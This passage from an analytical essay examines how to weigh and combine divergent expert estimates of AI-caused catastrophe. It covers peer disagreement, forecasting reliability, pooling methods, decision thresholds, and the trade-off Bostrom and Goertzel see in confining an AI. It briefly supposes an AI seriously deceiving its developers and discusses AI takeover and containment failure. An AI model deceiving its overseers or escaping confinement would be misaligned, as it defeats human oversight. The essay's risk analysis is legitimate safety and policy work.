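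Other evidence suggests that forecasting skill depends on the kind of question. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that they had done significantly worse when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them on conditional ones, such as what would happen to the stock market if a certain party won. The question of how likely a catastrophe is if someone builds ASI is also conditional, though human forecasters may not share this weakness.

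### Who gains from being believed?

OpenAI and Anthropic expect to sell shares to the public soon, and sceptics told AFP that frightening warnings make AI look powerful and worth investing in. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* calls AI extinction a story imposed by the industry. However, Bostrom published his book in 2014, before either company existed, and Hinton left Google in 2023 over his fears about AI.

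Optimists have interests as well. Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who dismisses some pessimists as company heads hoping that regulation will shut out their competitors. Andreessen invests in AI and could lose money if governments regulate it. Temperament may also affect estimates. Hinton has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to mood, and his own worry to being "mildly depressed".

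A motive for making a claim weakens a person's testimony as evidence, but it doesn't make their arguments any worse. If a company would issue the same warning whether or not its staff had good grounds for it, the warning shouldn't change an outsider's estimate. The staff may still have good reasons, which the outsider can judge separately. Excluding everyone with a stake wouldn't leave a better panel of experts, because the people with the least to gain often know the least about the subject.

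It helps to separate what an insider has seen from what he infers. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, does this for Jacob Coxon, whose resignation brought p(doom) to a mass audience. Coxon spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, so he can testify to what people there commonly think. But Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry, thinks that judging whether they are right is partly outside Coxon's expertise. An outsider could believe everything Coxon reports about his colleagues' fears without adopting their probabilities.

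### Two equals at 2% and 40%

Sometimes none of these grounds favours one person's estimate over another's. Philosophers call two people epistemic peers if they are equally well informed and equally likely to judge the question correctly. Suppose Ruth puts the risk of catastrophe at 2% and Omar puts it at 40%. They have read the same papers, have equally good forecasting records, and regarded each other as peers before comparing their answers.

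Adam Elga argued in 2007 that Ruth should ask what she would have expected before thinking the problem through. If someone had told her then that she and Omar would disagree this much, she would have thought each equally likely to be right, so she should think that now. If their two answers are treated as the only candidates, Ruth and Omar both arrive at 21%. Ruth's estimate rises tenfold, while Omar's only halves.

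David Christensen reached a similar view with an example about a restaurant bill. Two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out their equal shares in their heads, and one gets $43 and the other $45. Each should become much less sure of their own answer. Neither can use their own calculation to show that the other made a mistake, since that calculation is in dispute. Christensen allows an exception if one friend's answer is absurd, such as a share larger than the whole bill. Ruth may feel that 40% is absurd in this way, but Omar may feel the same about 2%, and they have no known figure, like the bill's total, to check either estimate against.

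Thomas Kelly objects that splitting the difference throws away the evidence they started with. Suppose the papers support 5%. Then Ruth read them almost correctly, and moving to 21% takes her further from the right answer. In Kelly's view, a peer's opinion adds to the original evidence but doesn't replace it, so whoever reasoned better should move less. But Omar also thinks he reasoned better, and Kelly's view could be true without helping either of them find out who did.

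Even so, Ruth can stay close to 2% only if she is very confident that Omar's reading is wrong. If she thinks there is an 80% chance that her reading is right and a 20% chance that his is, her estimate becomes 9.6%. To stay below 3%, she has to give his reading less than about a 2.6% chance, which few people would do for someone they had just called an equal.

Elga argues that in disputes like the one over AI, the two people may not be peers. He discusses two friends who disagree about abortion and about many connected moral and factual questions. Each thinks the other is wrong about most of those questions, and so has reason to expect the other to be wrong about abortion too. Similarly, if Omar thinks that AIs will develop their own goals, that people won't be able to switch them off, and that long theoretical arguments are trustworthy, Ruth may think he is wrong on all three points before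 they discuss the risk of catastrophe.

But Omar can dismiss Ruth in the same way. If Ruth has to judge Omar's reliability without relying on anything in dispute, as Christensen requires, she has almost nothing specific to AI to go on. She can still compare their care, their general knowledge and their records on other subjects. Without common ground, it is hard to show that two people are peers, and just as hard for either to show that they are the better judge.

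Real opponents often agree on more than their overall estimates suggest. Kokotajlo and Thorstad differ by a factor of more than three million in their overall estimates for Carlsmith's argument, but they gave the first premise 77% and 75% respectively, and both gave the last premise 98%. They could treat each other as peers on those two premises and argue about the ones in between.

Some differences also extend beyond AI. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who helped run the tournament, says that participants' beliefs about different risks were correlated, which may reflect a general belief about how fragile or resilient the world is. That would help anyone deciding how to weight the estimates, because such a belief can be checked against the record of pandemics, wars and financial crises.

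### Judging from outside

Most people who need an estimate are not parties to the dispute. If they have no opinion about goals or off switches, they can't follow Elga and trust an expert less for being wrong about them. People usually follow the consensus instead. When hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a statement on extinction risk in 2023, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, urged the world to take the developers' warnings seriously. Fisher and Severini object that he presented the statement as the view of all experts when the field was deeply divided. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, a quarter of researchers gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more, and the writer Richard Hanania concluded from this spread that there was no consensus to follow.

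An outsider can still look at how well each side answers the other. The mathematician and Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), describes arguments as coming in layers. First come the objections that occur to people as soon as they hear about the subject, then the standard replies, then replies to those, and so on. He says his own objections were in the first layer. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky in which his main point was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone. The recording never appeared, and he suspects this was because he had offered Yudkowsky nothing new.

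Gowers has since joined the advisory panel of an AI safety institute that Tsimerman founded. He says he is no expert and accepted because he doesn't know how worried he should be. He also admits that he had avoided reading about the subject, partly because he feared he would then have a duty to act. He wondered whether, if he came to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years, he could look his young grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce it. Others may avoid the subject for the same reason, so some people who would find the arguments convincing may never read them.

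His layers are a useful way to discount people who haven't done the reading, because an outsider can check whether someone has an answer to a well-known reply without knowing which side is right. They are less useful for choosing between people who have done it. People worried about AI risk write most of the literature on it, so their side may have more layers because it has more authors, and having the last word doesn't make it correct. Gowers doesn't recommend a probability. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had gone well past the first layer, and their estimates hardly changed.

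## When should the estimates not be merged into one number?

Pooling and weighting are useful only if the estimates contain some information about the risk. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the estimates contain too little for governments to use. They don't object to extinction forecasts as an academic activity, and they accept that companies may find them helpful. They reissued the essay in autumn 2026, when p(doom) was in the headlines, and said the newer estimates were no more rigorous than the old ones.

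### No past cases, no theory and no score

A forecaster can try to defend a probability to a sceptic by pointing to past cases, deriving it from a reliable theory, or asking for trust in her judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail for human extinction from AI.

Insurers predict a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, a group known as a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some intuition, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes for AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether developers can build superintelligence or whether they would lose control of it.

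Asteroids are the exception among threats to humanity because there is a physical theory for them. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and how governments will respond to it.

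The remaining basis for an estimate is judgment. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too small to distinguish from zero on the organisers' graph. These estimates differ by a factor of at least 100. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found speculation instead of quantitative models. One idea was that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

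A good record might still earn a forecaster some trust, but only on similar questions. If someone who had called every election correctly announced that aliens would land within a year, few people would believe it. Records are also a poor test of how well people forecast rare events. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one reports it exactly and the other never goes below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, it would take about a hundred million questions for the first forecaster's better logarithmic score to become clear, and about a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that nobody could detect a habit of exaggerating rare risks.

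These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, which makes a small difference in skill hard to distinguish from luck. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough with the logarithmic score. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, roughly a thousand would be enough. That is still far more than the tournament's 172 questions, and it would test forecasters on rare events in general, not on superintelligence.

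Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring pushes estimates up. The logarithmic score has an infinite penalty for giving 0% to something that happens, so they think an unsure forecaster should state the higher end of her range. But as they note in a footnote, the score rewards stating the mean, which for one unsure person is her probability of catastrophe.

They are more convincing about the long wait for results. To avoid that wait, the tournament's organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting one another's forecasts. It had already produced forecasts of the effects of Covid-19 policies that were as good as those from ordinary scoring. The method assumes that effort brings people closer to the truth, and that they have no better guide than the truth to what others will predict. If there is little evidence to find, forecasters in a future tournament could score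 well by staying near the published medians of the last one, and their answers would then converge even if nobody had learned anything.

The last step of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is political. They hold that a government that limits people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that a liberal democracy shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. For example, a government that restricts the open release of AI models should be able to explain to the people and companies who benefit from open models why they must give them up, and it can't do that by citing a panel's median of 3%.

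### What the replies establish

Defenders of forecasting reply that a decision implies a probability whether or not anyone states it. Suppose a safety rule is justified only if the risk of catastrophe is above 2%. A minister who rejects the rule after weighing its drawbacks against the risk is treating the risk as lower than 2%. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to have a figure in mind themselves. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, they remarked that this was about a thousand times too high for the label, which implies a limit of around 0.015%.

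They also write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. Aryeh Englander objected in a comment on their blog, AI Snake Oil, that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it. The essay puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, which is reasonable if continued development is the normal state. Someone who sees development as an experiment on the whole population could demand the same justification from the developers, since the people exposed to the risk haven't agreed to it.

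Another reply is that anyone can score forecasts of nearer events, including events without an obvious precedent. Forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion. But Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting works in geopolitics, and they welcome forecasts of meaningful AI milestones. They agreed with a Metaculus forecast of 96% for "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, because the question defines parity by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Accuracy on such questions is weak evidence of who is right about extinction, and in the tournament it was almost uncorrelated with people's estimates of long-term risk.

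Avoiding numbers would also make experts harder to understand. *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* (Morgan, 2014) describes a test in which senior science advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency gave numerical meanings to words proposed for its cancer guidelines. The lowest probability they would call "likely" varied by a factor of about ten thousand between advisers, and one adviser called some probabilities "likely" that another called "not likely". A government that hears only that human extinction from AI is unlikely could take this to mean 10% or one in a million.

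One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a different objection, that governments can't tell from a p(doom) what their policies would change. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids assuming nobody tries to deflect them, then work out how much deflection would reduce it. AI has no such baseline, because companies work on making their systems controllable anyway in order to sell them. Forecasters can partly solve this by naming a policy in the question. Marcus Williams's reported 70%, for example, applies only if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown.

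Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody has shown any of these estimates to be accurate, and that a bare number is a poor reason for restricting anyone. They haven't shown that the risk is small, or that governments would decide better without probabilities. The replies make a good case for stating beliefs as numbers, but they don't make the existing numbers more reliable. A government could meet the demand for reasons by publishing a fault tree and explaining why particular steps worry it. A merged estimate is harder to defend this way, because the experts behind it may have had conflicting reasons.

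### Averages that nobody believes

Averaging expert predictions can cancel out errors that differ from person to person, so Shendruk (2026) goes too far in *Stop trusting the extinction math* by saying that combining them just turns many baseless numbers into a single baseless one. But averaging can't cancel errors that everyone shares, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect shared errors here. Risk analysts have an older objection to averaging that applies even when every expert is well informed.

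The objection to merging estimates comes from climate research, where experts may use different theories of how the climate works. In 1995, Granger Morgan and David Keith published the judgments of a group of climate experts. Keith then considered what to do with such judgments in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* (1996). Morgan generally advises showing the range of judgments instead of combining them. He warns that if the experts rely on very different models of the science, the combined result may not represent anyone's judgment.

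Suppose one expert expects AI to change abruptly as it passes human level, so that good behaviour before then is little evidence of good behaviour afterwards, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 90%. Another expects each generation of AI to behave much like the last and puts the chance at 2%. Averaging the two gives 46%, which doesn't represent either expert's view.

An outsider who can't tell which expert is right may still reasonably settle on 46%, but she shouldn't present her own belief as theirs. Her estimate would also change differently with new evidence than a 46% based on a single theory. Suppose the first expert gives a 50% chance that an AI will seriously deceive its developers next year, the second gives 5%, and neither would change his overall estimate whether or not it happens. If the deception happens, the outsider should favour the first expert by ten to one, and her estimate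 rises to 82%. If it doesn't, her estimate falls to about 32%. Someone who reached 46% from one theory might not change her estimate at all, and readers of a published average can't tell which kind of 46% it is.

Morgan's firmest advice is that analysts should never combine experts' distributions before putting them into a nonlinear model, meaning one whose output isn't a weighted sum of its inputs. A fault tree is nonlinear because it multiplies its inputs. With equal weights, averaging Bostrom's and Goertzel's estimates for each parameter gave a total of 26%, while averaging their totals gave 31%. An analyst can avoid choosing between these methods by running the tree once for each man and reporting both totals.

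Morgan also doubts that every subject has experts who can predict it. The more an outcome depends on how people and societies behave, the more he would question whether anyone can predict it, and catastrophe from AI depends heavily on that behavior. His paper *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014) recommends elicitation only when the best available research can't support a decision in time.

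### Keeping the answers apart

The simplest alternative to an average is to publish all the answers, or enough of them to show how they are spread. The share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that it is right, however. Morgan chooses experts to cover every major school of thought, not to represent a profession. If four of his ten experts share a theory, that reflects whom he invited and is no reason to give the theory a weight of 40%. The AI Impacts survey gives a better measure of how common each view is among researchers, but it doesn't measure how likely each view is to be true.

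Another option is to report a separate figure for each worldview cluster. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics' final median was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%. These average about 10%, which is five times the most worried sceptic's estimate and half the concerned group's median. Separate figures describe both groups better, but the gap between them is large partly because the organisers recruited people from opposite ends of the debate.

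Grouping people by their totals can also put opponents together. Wallace and the anonymous engineer both gave Carlsmith's scenario 2%, but for very different reasons. It would be more informative to group experts by what they think about each step of the argument, and to fix the groups before looking at the totals. Some people won't fit into any group. For example, many of the researchers in Field's survey must have agreed with statements from both of his clusters.

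### Experts who decline to answer

Svenska Dagbladet, a Swedish newspaper, asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk that advanced AI will cause human extinction before 2050, or a comparably permanent and serious loss of human control over the future. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, the most pessimistic answers, between 60% and 80%, came from three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg. Others said the risk was low and the evidence for a catastrophe very weak. A third group said far too little is known to make an estimate.

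Every pooling rule needs a number from each person, so the third group drops out of the result. Omni doesn't give the size of the groups, so suppose, for illustration, that 3 people answered 70%, 20 answered 5%, 12 answered 1% and 15 declined. The mean of the 35 answers is 9.2%, and a headline might report that 50 researchers see a 9% risk. Counting each refusal as 50% would raise the mean to 21%, but someone who says that nobody knows isn't saying that catastrophe is as likely as survival. If the 15 could have given any answer from 0% to 100%, the mean for all 50 would lie between 6% and 36%. The newspaper could avoid the problem by reporting the 15 refusals next to the 9%.

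An expert with low confidence still has an estimate, which is different from not knowing. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks* reports that experts in a study of two flame retardants could tick "very low confidence" but wished they also had a box for "I don't know" or for questions outside their expertise.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

People who can't settle on a probability may still be able to rule some out. An imprecise probability represents such a belief as a range or other set of probabilities that the person considers reasonable. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* lets experts state bounds instead of an exact figure. Hubinger's "more than 10%" is such a bound.

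When new evidence arrives, the person updates every probability in the set. For example, evidence that multiplies the odds by four turns a range of 10% to 51% into one of 31% to 81%. The range is wider in percentage points, although she knows more. In odds, the top of the range is still about nine times the bottom. To narrow it, she needs either a reason to discard some of the probabilities or evidence whose strength differs between them. If she starts with every probability between 0% and 100%, this kind of updating will never narrow the range, because some of them are low enough to stay near zero whatever evidence she sees.

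*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes a related method that separates evidence from ignorance. Its example is a die with only three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the "Belief" for rolling a star is 1/6. Two sides are blank, so at most four could have stars, and the "Plausibility" is 4/6. An AI expert would similarly divide 100% among certainty that catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. Belief is the share for certainty that it will happen, and Plausibility is that share plus the share for ignorance.

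| | Certain it happens | Certain it doesn't | Ignorance | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling a star | 16.7% | 33.3% | 50% | 16.7% | 66.7% |
| 25% risk, no ignorance | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| 25% risk, great ignorance | 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 0.1% | 99.7% |

Lohn calculates an ordinary probability from the first two columns alone, by dividing the first by their sum. This gives 25% in both AI examples, although the expert in the last row has hardly any evidence. The concerned group and the sceptics could even have the same Belief in catastrophe, and differ only over the case against it and how much they don't know. Other conversions are possible. If the expert in the last row instead divided her ignorance equally between the two outcomes, her probability would be about 50%.

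Combining several experts' estimates is harder. Lohn takes two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe and have independent evidence. If they don't know what to make of the remaining 85% and 80%, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 32% and its Plausibility is 100%. If they instead assign the remainder to no catastrophe, Dempster's rule, a standard method, gives 4.2% for both Belief and Plausibility. Yager's rule treats the conflict between the experts as ignorance and gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. The combined Belief can therefore change tenfold depending on how the analyst treats ignorance and conflict, without any new evidence about AI.

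Lohn acknowledges this weakness, and says policymakers should be as sceptical of these figures as of probabilities. His practical suggestion, which doesn't depend on the formulas, is that policymakers keep asking for a probability but also ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe.

### What a range of 10% to 51% means

The 2017 model gives a 10% chance of catastrophe on Goertzel's arguments and 51% on Bostrom's. Someone who thinks one of the two must be right about each parameter, but won't say how much weight either deserves, can use this range as an imprecise probability. It isn't a confidence interval, because nobody has calculated the chance that the right figure lies inside it. It also doesn't show the limits of expert opinion, since it covers only two people, and Baum and colleagues chose the numbers for both. The range and Baum and colleagues' 25% figure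 are both conditional on the arrival of an ASI that nothing deters.

Baum and colleagues warn that other positions could put the figure almost anywhere. This matters more for a range than for an average, because an extra view with little weight hardly changes an average. Suppose a third expert agrees with Goertzel except that he puts the chance of humans failing to give an AI safe goals at 0.1%. His total would be 0.025%, and a range that included him would run from 0.025% to 51%, however few people found him convincing. An analyst who reports a range doesn't have to choose weights, but still has to choose whose views to include.

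Including more views makes the range more likely to contain the right answer, but also less useful. For the safety rule that is worth its cost only above 2%, a range of 10% to 51% is enough to decide because it lies entirely above 2%, but a range of 0.025% to 51% is not, because it extends below 2%. With the wider range, the minister would need either a good reason to exclude the most extreme view or a rule for making decisions that the range doesn't settle.

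## What does the spread imply for assessing the risk and acting on it?

Every measure against a catastrophe has an action threshold, the probability of catastrophe at which the measure is just worth its cost. Suppose a safety measure costs 5 units and saves 100 if a catastrophe would otherwise occur. The threshold is the cost divided by the loss averted:

threshold = 5 / 100 = 5%

One group of experts puts the probability at 1%, so it expects the measure to save 1 unit on average and rejects it. Another group says 30%, expects the measure to save 30 units, and supports it. Their disagreement affects the decision only because the threshold, the probability at which the measure's expected savings equal its cost, lies between their estimates. If the measure cost 0.5 units, the threshold would be 0.5% and both groups would support it. If it cost 40 units, the threshold would be 40% and both would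 reject it.

The size of a disagreement is therefore a poor guide to its importance. Estimates of 0.0001% and 1% differ by a factor of ten thousand but lead to the same decision about this measure, while estimates of 4% and 6% lead to opposite decisions.

Some regulators use a fixed limit on risk instead. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that many risk frameworks class a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as "intolerable" and would normally require it to be reduced. The experts in the MIT Delphi study put 18 of 24 areas of AI risk above 10%, and five areas above 10% even assuming cost-effective precautions, though their definition of catastrophe included events far smaller than extinction. A fixed limit doesn't account for the cost of a measure or whether it works.

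The threshold also depends on how the cost and the losses are distributed. If a company bears the full cost of 5 but would suffer only 10 of the 100 units of loss, its own threshold is 50%, so even a chief executive who believes the 30% estimate has no financial reason to act alone. The Delphi experts thought that users and the public would bear most of the harm but could do little to prevent it. MIT Sloan quotes one of the researchers as saying that laws and treaties may become necessary for this reason.

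### Is it worth finding out who is right first?

An outsider who gives the two groups equal weight puts the probability at 15.5%, so she expects a net gain of 15.5 − 5 = 10.5 from the measure. If she could first learn which group is right, she would take the measure only if it was the 30% group, for a gain of 25, and otherwise gain nothing. Her expected gain would then be half of 25, or 12.5, so the knowledge is worth 2 units to her.

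| Cost of the measure | Expected gain without knowing | Expected gain if she learns first | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 12.5 | 2 |
| 15.5 | 0 | 7.25 | 7.25 |
| 20 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Knowing is worth most when the cost is 15.5, because that is where she finds the choice hardest.

Real evidence seldom settles who is right. Suppose a test for deception has a 50% chance of an alarming result if the worried group is right and 5% if the sceptics are. A reassuring result would lower the decision-maker's estimate from 15.5% to 11%, still above the 5% threshold for taking a measure that costs 5 units. She would take the measure whatever the result, so the test is worthless to her, even though it would change her beliefs a good deal. If the measure cost 20 units, the same test would be worth about 2 units, because an alarming result would raise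 her estimate to 27% and change her decision.

Waiting for evidence can also make a measure less effective. If waiting reduced the loss the measure averts from 100 units to less than about 87, she would do better to act immediately, even if waiting was certain to reveal the truth.

A current example is METR's report of 5 November 2026 on Anthropic, described in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models helped. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which it called proprietary. A sceptic replied that the report "is missing too much", and Ajeya Cotra of METR agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. Anthropic would bear the downsides of publishing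 such evidence, while most of the benefit would go to others, so it may publish much less than the public needs.

People who disagree about timing will also disagree about whether to wait for that evidence. The blogger Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano now thinks an AI takeover could come within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause. If Christiano is right, after a year of collecting data it could be too late for a pause to help. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2060 loses very little by waiting a year.

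### Do a few extreme answers decide?

Expected loss is the probability multiplied by the size of the loss, so averaging the experts' expected losses is the same as multiplying the loss by their mean probability. High estimates therefore have a large effect on the result. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey the mean estimate was 18.3% and the median 10%, so a measure worth taking only if the probability is above 15% would be justified by the mean but not by the median.

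One objection is that using the mean lets a few extreme answers determine policy. Suppose 95 experts say 1% and five say 90%. The mean is 5.45%, and the five account for more than four fifths of it. The measure that costs 5 is then just worth taking. If just one of the five switched to 1%, the mean would fall to 4.56% and the measure would no longer be worthwhile.

That is uncomfortable, but the arithmetic is correct. If 95 engineers thought a bridge was sound and five thought it would almost certainly collapse, it would be sensible to take a short detour. Giving the five the same weight as the others means accepting a 5% chance that they are right. If the outsider thinks they answered carelessly or wanted to shock, she should give them less weight, and she would reject the measure if their combined weight fell below about 4.5%.

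Using the median avoids the problem but creates a worse one. If 51 experts said 1% and 49 said 90%, the median would be 1%, and the outsider who relied on it would ignore nearly half the experts.

About 390 people gave the high answers in the AI Impacts survey. By the rough estimate given earlier, the most worried quarter averaged about 51%. Halving their answers would lower the overall mean to about 12%, which is still well above the threshold for a measure that requires 5% but too low for one that requires 15%. Policymakers could try the same check on any measure whose case depends on high estimates.

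Extreme views about the stakes can have more influence than extreme probabilities. Because no probability can exceed 100%, one respondent out of 1,489 can move the mean by less than 0.07 percentage points, but there is no upper limit on the size of the loss. Someone who counts all future generations might value the loss at 100,000 units instead of 100. The probability needed to justify a measure costing 5 units would then fall from 5% to 0.005%, well below the sceptics' 1%.

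### Deciding without weights

Someone who won't assign weights to the two groups needs a different rule, such as maximin, which means choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome. The worst outcome is a loss of 5 units with the measure and 100 without it, so a person who follows maximin takes the measure.

Minimax regret compares each option with what would have been best in hindsight. If she takes the measure and no catastrophe was coming, her regret is the 5 units she lost by taking it. If she doesn't take it and the catastrophe comes, she loses 100 units when she could have lost 5, so her regret is 95. Under this rule she chooses the option with the smaller maximum regret, which is again the measure.

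A person can also apply either rule to the two groups' expected losses instead of to the final outcomes. Under every version, the measure is worth taking at a cost of 5, but the versions start to give different answers as the cost rises. The last column also includes the loss of 20 units of benefits from AI if the measure is taken and AI would have been safe anyway.

| Rule | Take the measure if it costs less than | Cost of 5, plus 20 in forgone benefits |
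|---|---|---|
| Expected value, equal weights | 15.5 | reject |
| Maximin over outcomes | 100 | take |
| Minimax regret over outcomes | 50 | take |
| Maximin over the two groups' expected losses | 30 | take |
| Minimax regret over the two groups' expected losses | 15.5 | reject |

Forgone benefits are central to the case against regulation. Opponents argue that premature rules would sacrifice large gains and cede ground to China, according to AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a survey of American voters. Including forgone benefits in the example raises the threshold for adopting the measure from 5% to about 21%. The outsider at 15.5% now expects to lose 21.9 units with the measure and 15.5 without it, so she rejects it. Finding out who is right is now worth 5.5 units to her, up from 2.

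Maximin gives absurd results at the extremes. A person following it would accept a certain loss of 99 to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing 100. The result also depends on which disasters she thinks to list. If she adds the possibility that delaying AI prevents it from stopping a pandemic that would also cause a loss of 100, the worst outcome with the measure becomes a loss of 105, and she has to reject the measure however unlikely the pandemic is.

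Minimax regret over the groups gives the same answer as equal weights here only because there are two groups. If a third group put the risk at 90%, the highest acceptable cost would rise to 45.5, even if the decision-maker thought that group was almost certainly wrong. Anyone who objects to averages because they give extreme views too much influence should object even more to this rule.

### Two worried experts, opposite measures

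The measure considered so far works equally well whichever expert is right. But experts who agree that the risk is high may still disagree about which measures would reduce it. Baum and colleagues give the example of confinement, on which Bostrom and Goertzel disagree. Confinement means isolating an AI so that it can't exchange unauthorised information with the outside world. Developers might disconnect it from the internet and put it in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.

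Confinement should make it harder for the AI to gain a decisive advantage, which lowers P3, the chance that containment fails. But an isolated AI may also have fewer opportunities to learn human values, which would raise P4, the chance that humans fail to give it safe goals. Bostrom proposed a single international project whose scientists would be physically isolated and communicate through one carefully vetted channel. Goertzel criticised the proposal and argued that an AI is less likely to go wrong if it engages with many human minds while it modifies itself. (The two are partly discussing different things, since the passage from Bostrom isolates the scientists, not the AI.)

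Baum and colleagues don't estimate how much confinement would change P3 or P4. Suppose it cuts both men's estimates of P3 by a third, and raises Bostrom's estimate of P4 to 1 and Goertzel's to 0.7.

| | P3 | P4 | P5 | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, without confinement | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 51% |
| Bostrom, with confinement | 0.4 | 1 | 0.95 | 38% |
| Goertzel, without confinement | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 10% |
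| Goertzel, with confinement | 0.33 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 12% |

Bostrom already thinks that humans will probably fail to give an AI safe goals, so isolating the AI can raise his P4 by only a ninth. Any confinement that cuts P3 by more than a tenth therefore lowers his total. Goertzel's P4 could more than double. With Baum and colleagues' weights, confinement would lower the total only from 25.4% to 24.3%, which makes it look almost pointless, although it matters a good deal on Bostrom's numbers.

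The trade-off depends on what the enclosure contains. Baum and colleagues suggest including a large record of human decisions and ethical reflection, so that the AI could learn values without contact with the outside world. If that worked, confinement might reduce the risk under both men's numbers.

Similar disputes arise over whether to race or pause. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, describes two camps that both expect superintelligence to arrive soon and be overwhelmingly powerful. One camp thinks its builders will be able to control it, so the danger is that a rival builds it first. The other thinks nobody will be able to control it, so it makes no difference who builds it first. The first camp therefore has a reason to race and the second has a reason to stop, but a survey that asked only about dates and capabilities would not distinguish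 them. Two of the paper's four authors work at ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence.

A measure's effectiveness can also depend on what other countries do. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the Trump administration's objection to a pause: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." This objection doesn't depend on how dangerous AI is. If an American pause that costs 5 units would prevent only a tenth of the expected loss, because others would build the same systems, its threshold is 50%. The threshold for a joint pause that costs the same but would prevent nine tenths of the loss is 5.6%. Someone who puts the risk at 30% could therefore reject a national pause and support a treaty.

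### How much is removing the risk worth?

Growiec and Prettner estimate the stakes with an economic model. They imagine a benevolent planner who chooses whether humanity should accept transformative AI. Without it, consumption grows by 1.75% a year. With it, consumption grows by 30% a year, unless the AI is misaligned and everyone dies immediately. The planner gives less weight to the future, at a rate of 3% a year, and measures the value of consumption C as

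u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

where a higher θ means that extra wealth loses its value faster. When θ is 1, the formula becomes the logarithm of C, so every doubling of consumption is worth the same. The planner would then accept a risk of extinction of up to about 45%. When θ is 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, the value can never exceed 2 however rich people become, and the planner would accept at most 0.28%. (One sentence in the paper has 0.0028%, but the table and the discussion have 0.28%.)

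The groups at 1% and 30% would therefore both reject transformative AI if θ is 1.5, and both accept it if θ is 1. In this model, their disagreement about probability doesn't change the decision, which depends on how much extra wealth is worth.

Growiec and Prettner also ask how much the planner would pay to remove the risk if nobody could stop AI development. With θ at 1, she would give up 87.5% of all consumption, every year for ever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. For a 1% chance of immediate extinction, followed by a 1% chance of extinction fifty years later, she would still give up about 25%. In this case the share of consumption that she keeps when she pays to remove an immediate risk p is

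e^(−p × (log C₀ + g/ρ))

where g is the growth rate, ρ is the discount rate, and C₀ is today's consumption as a multiple of the level at which life has no value to the planner.

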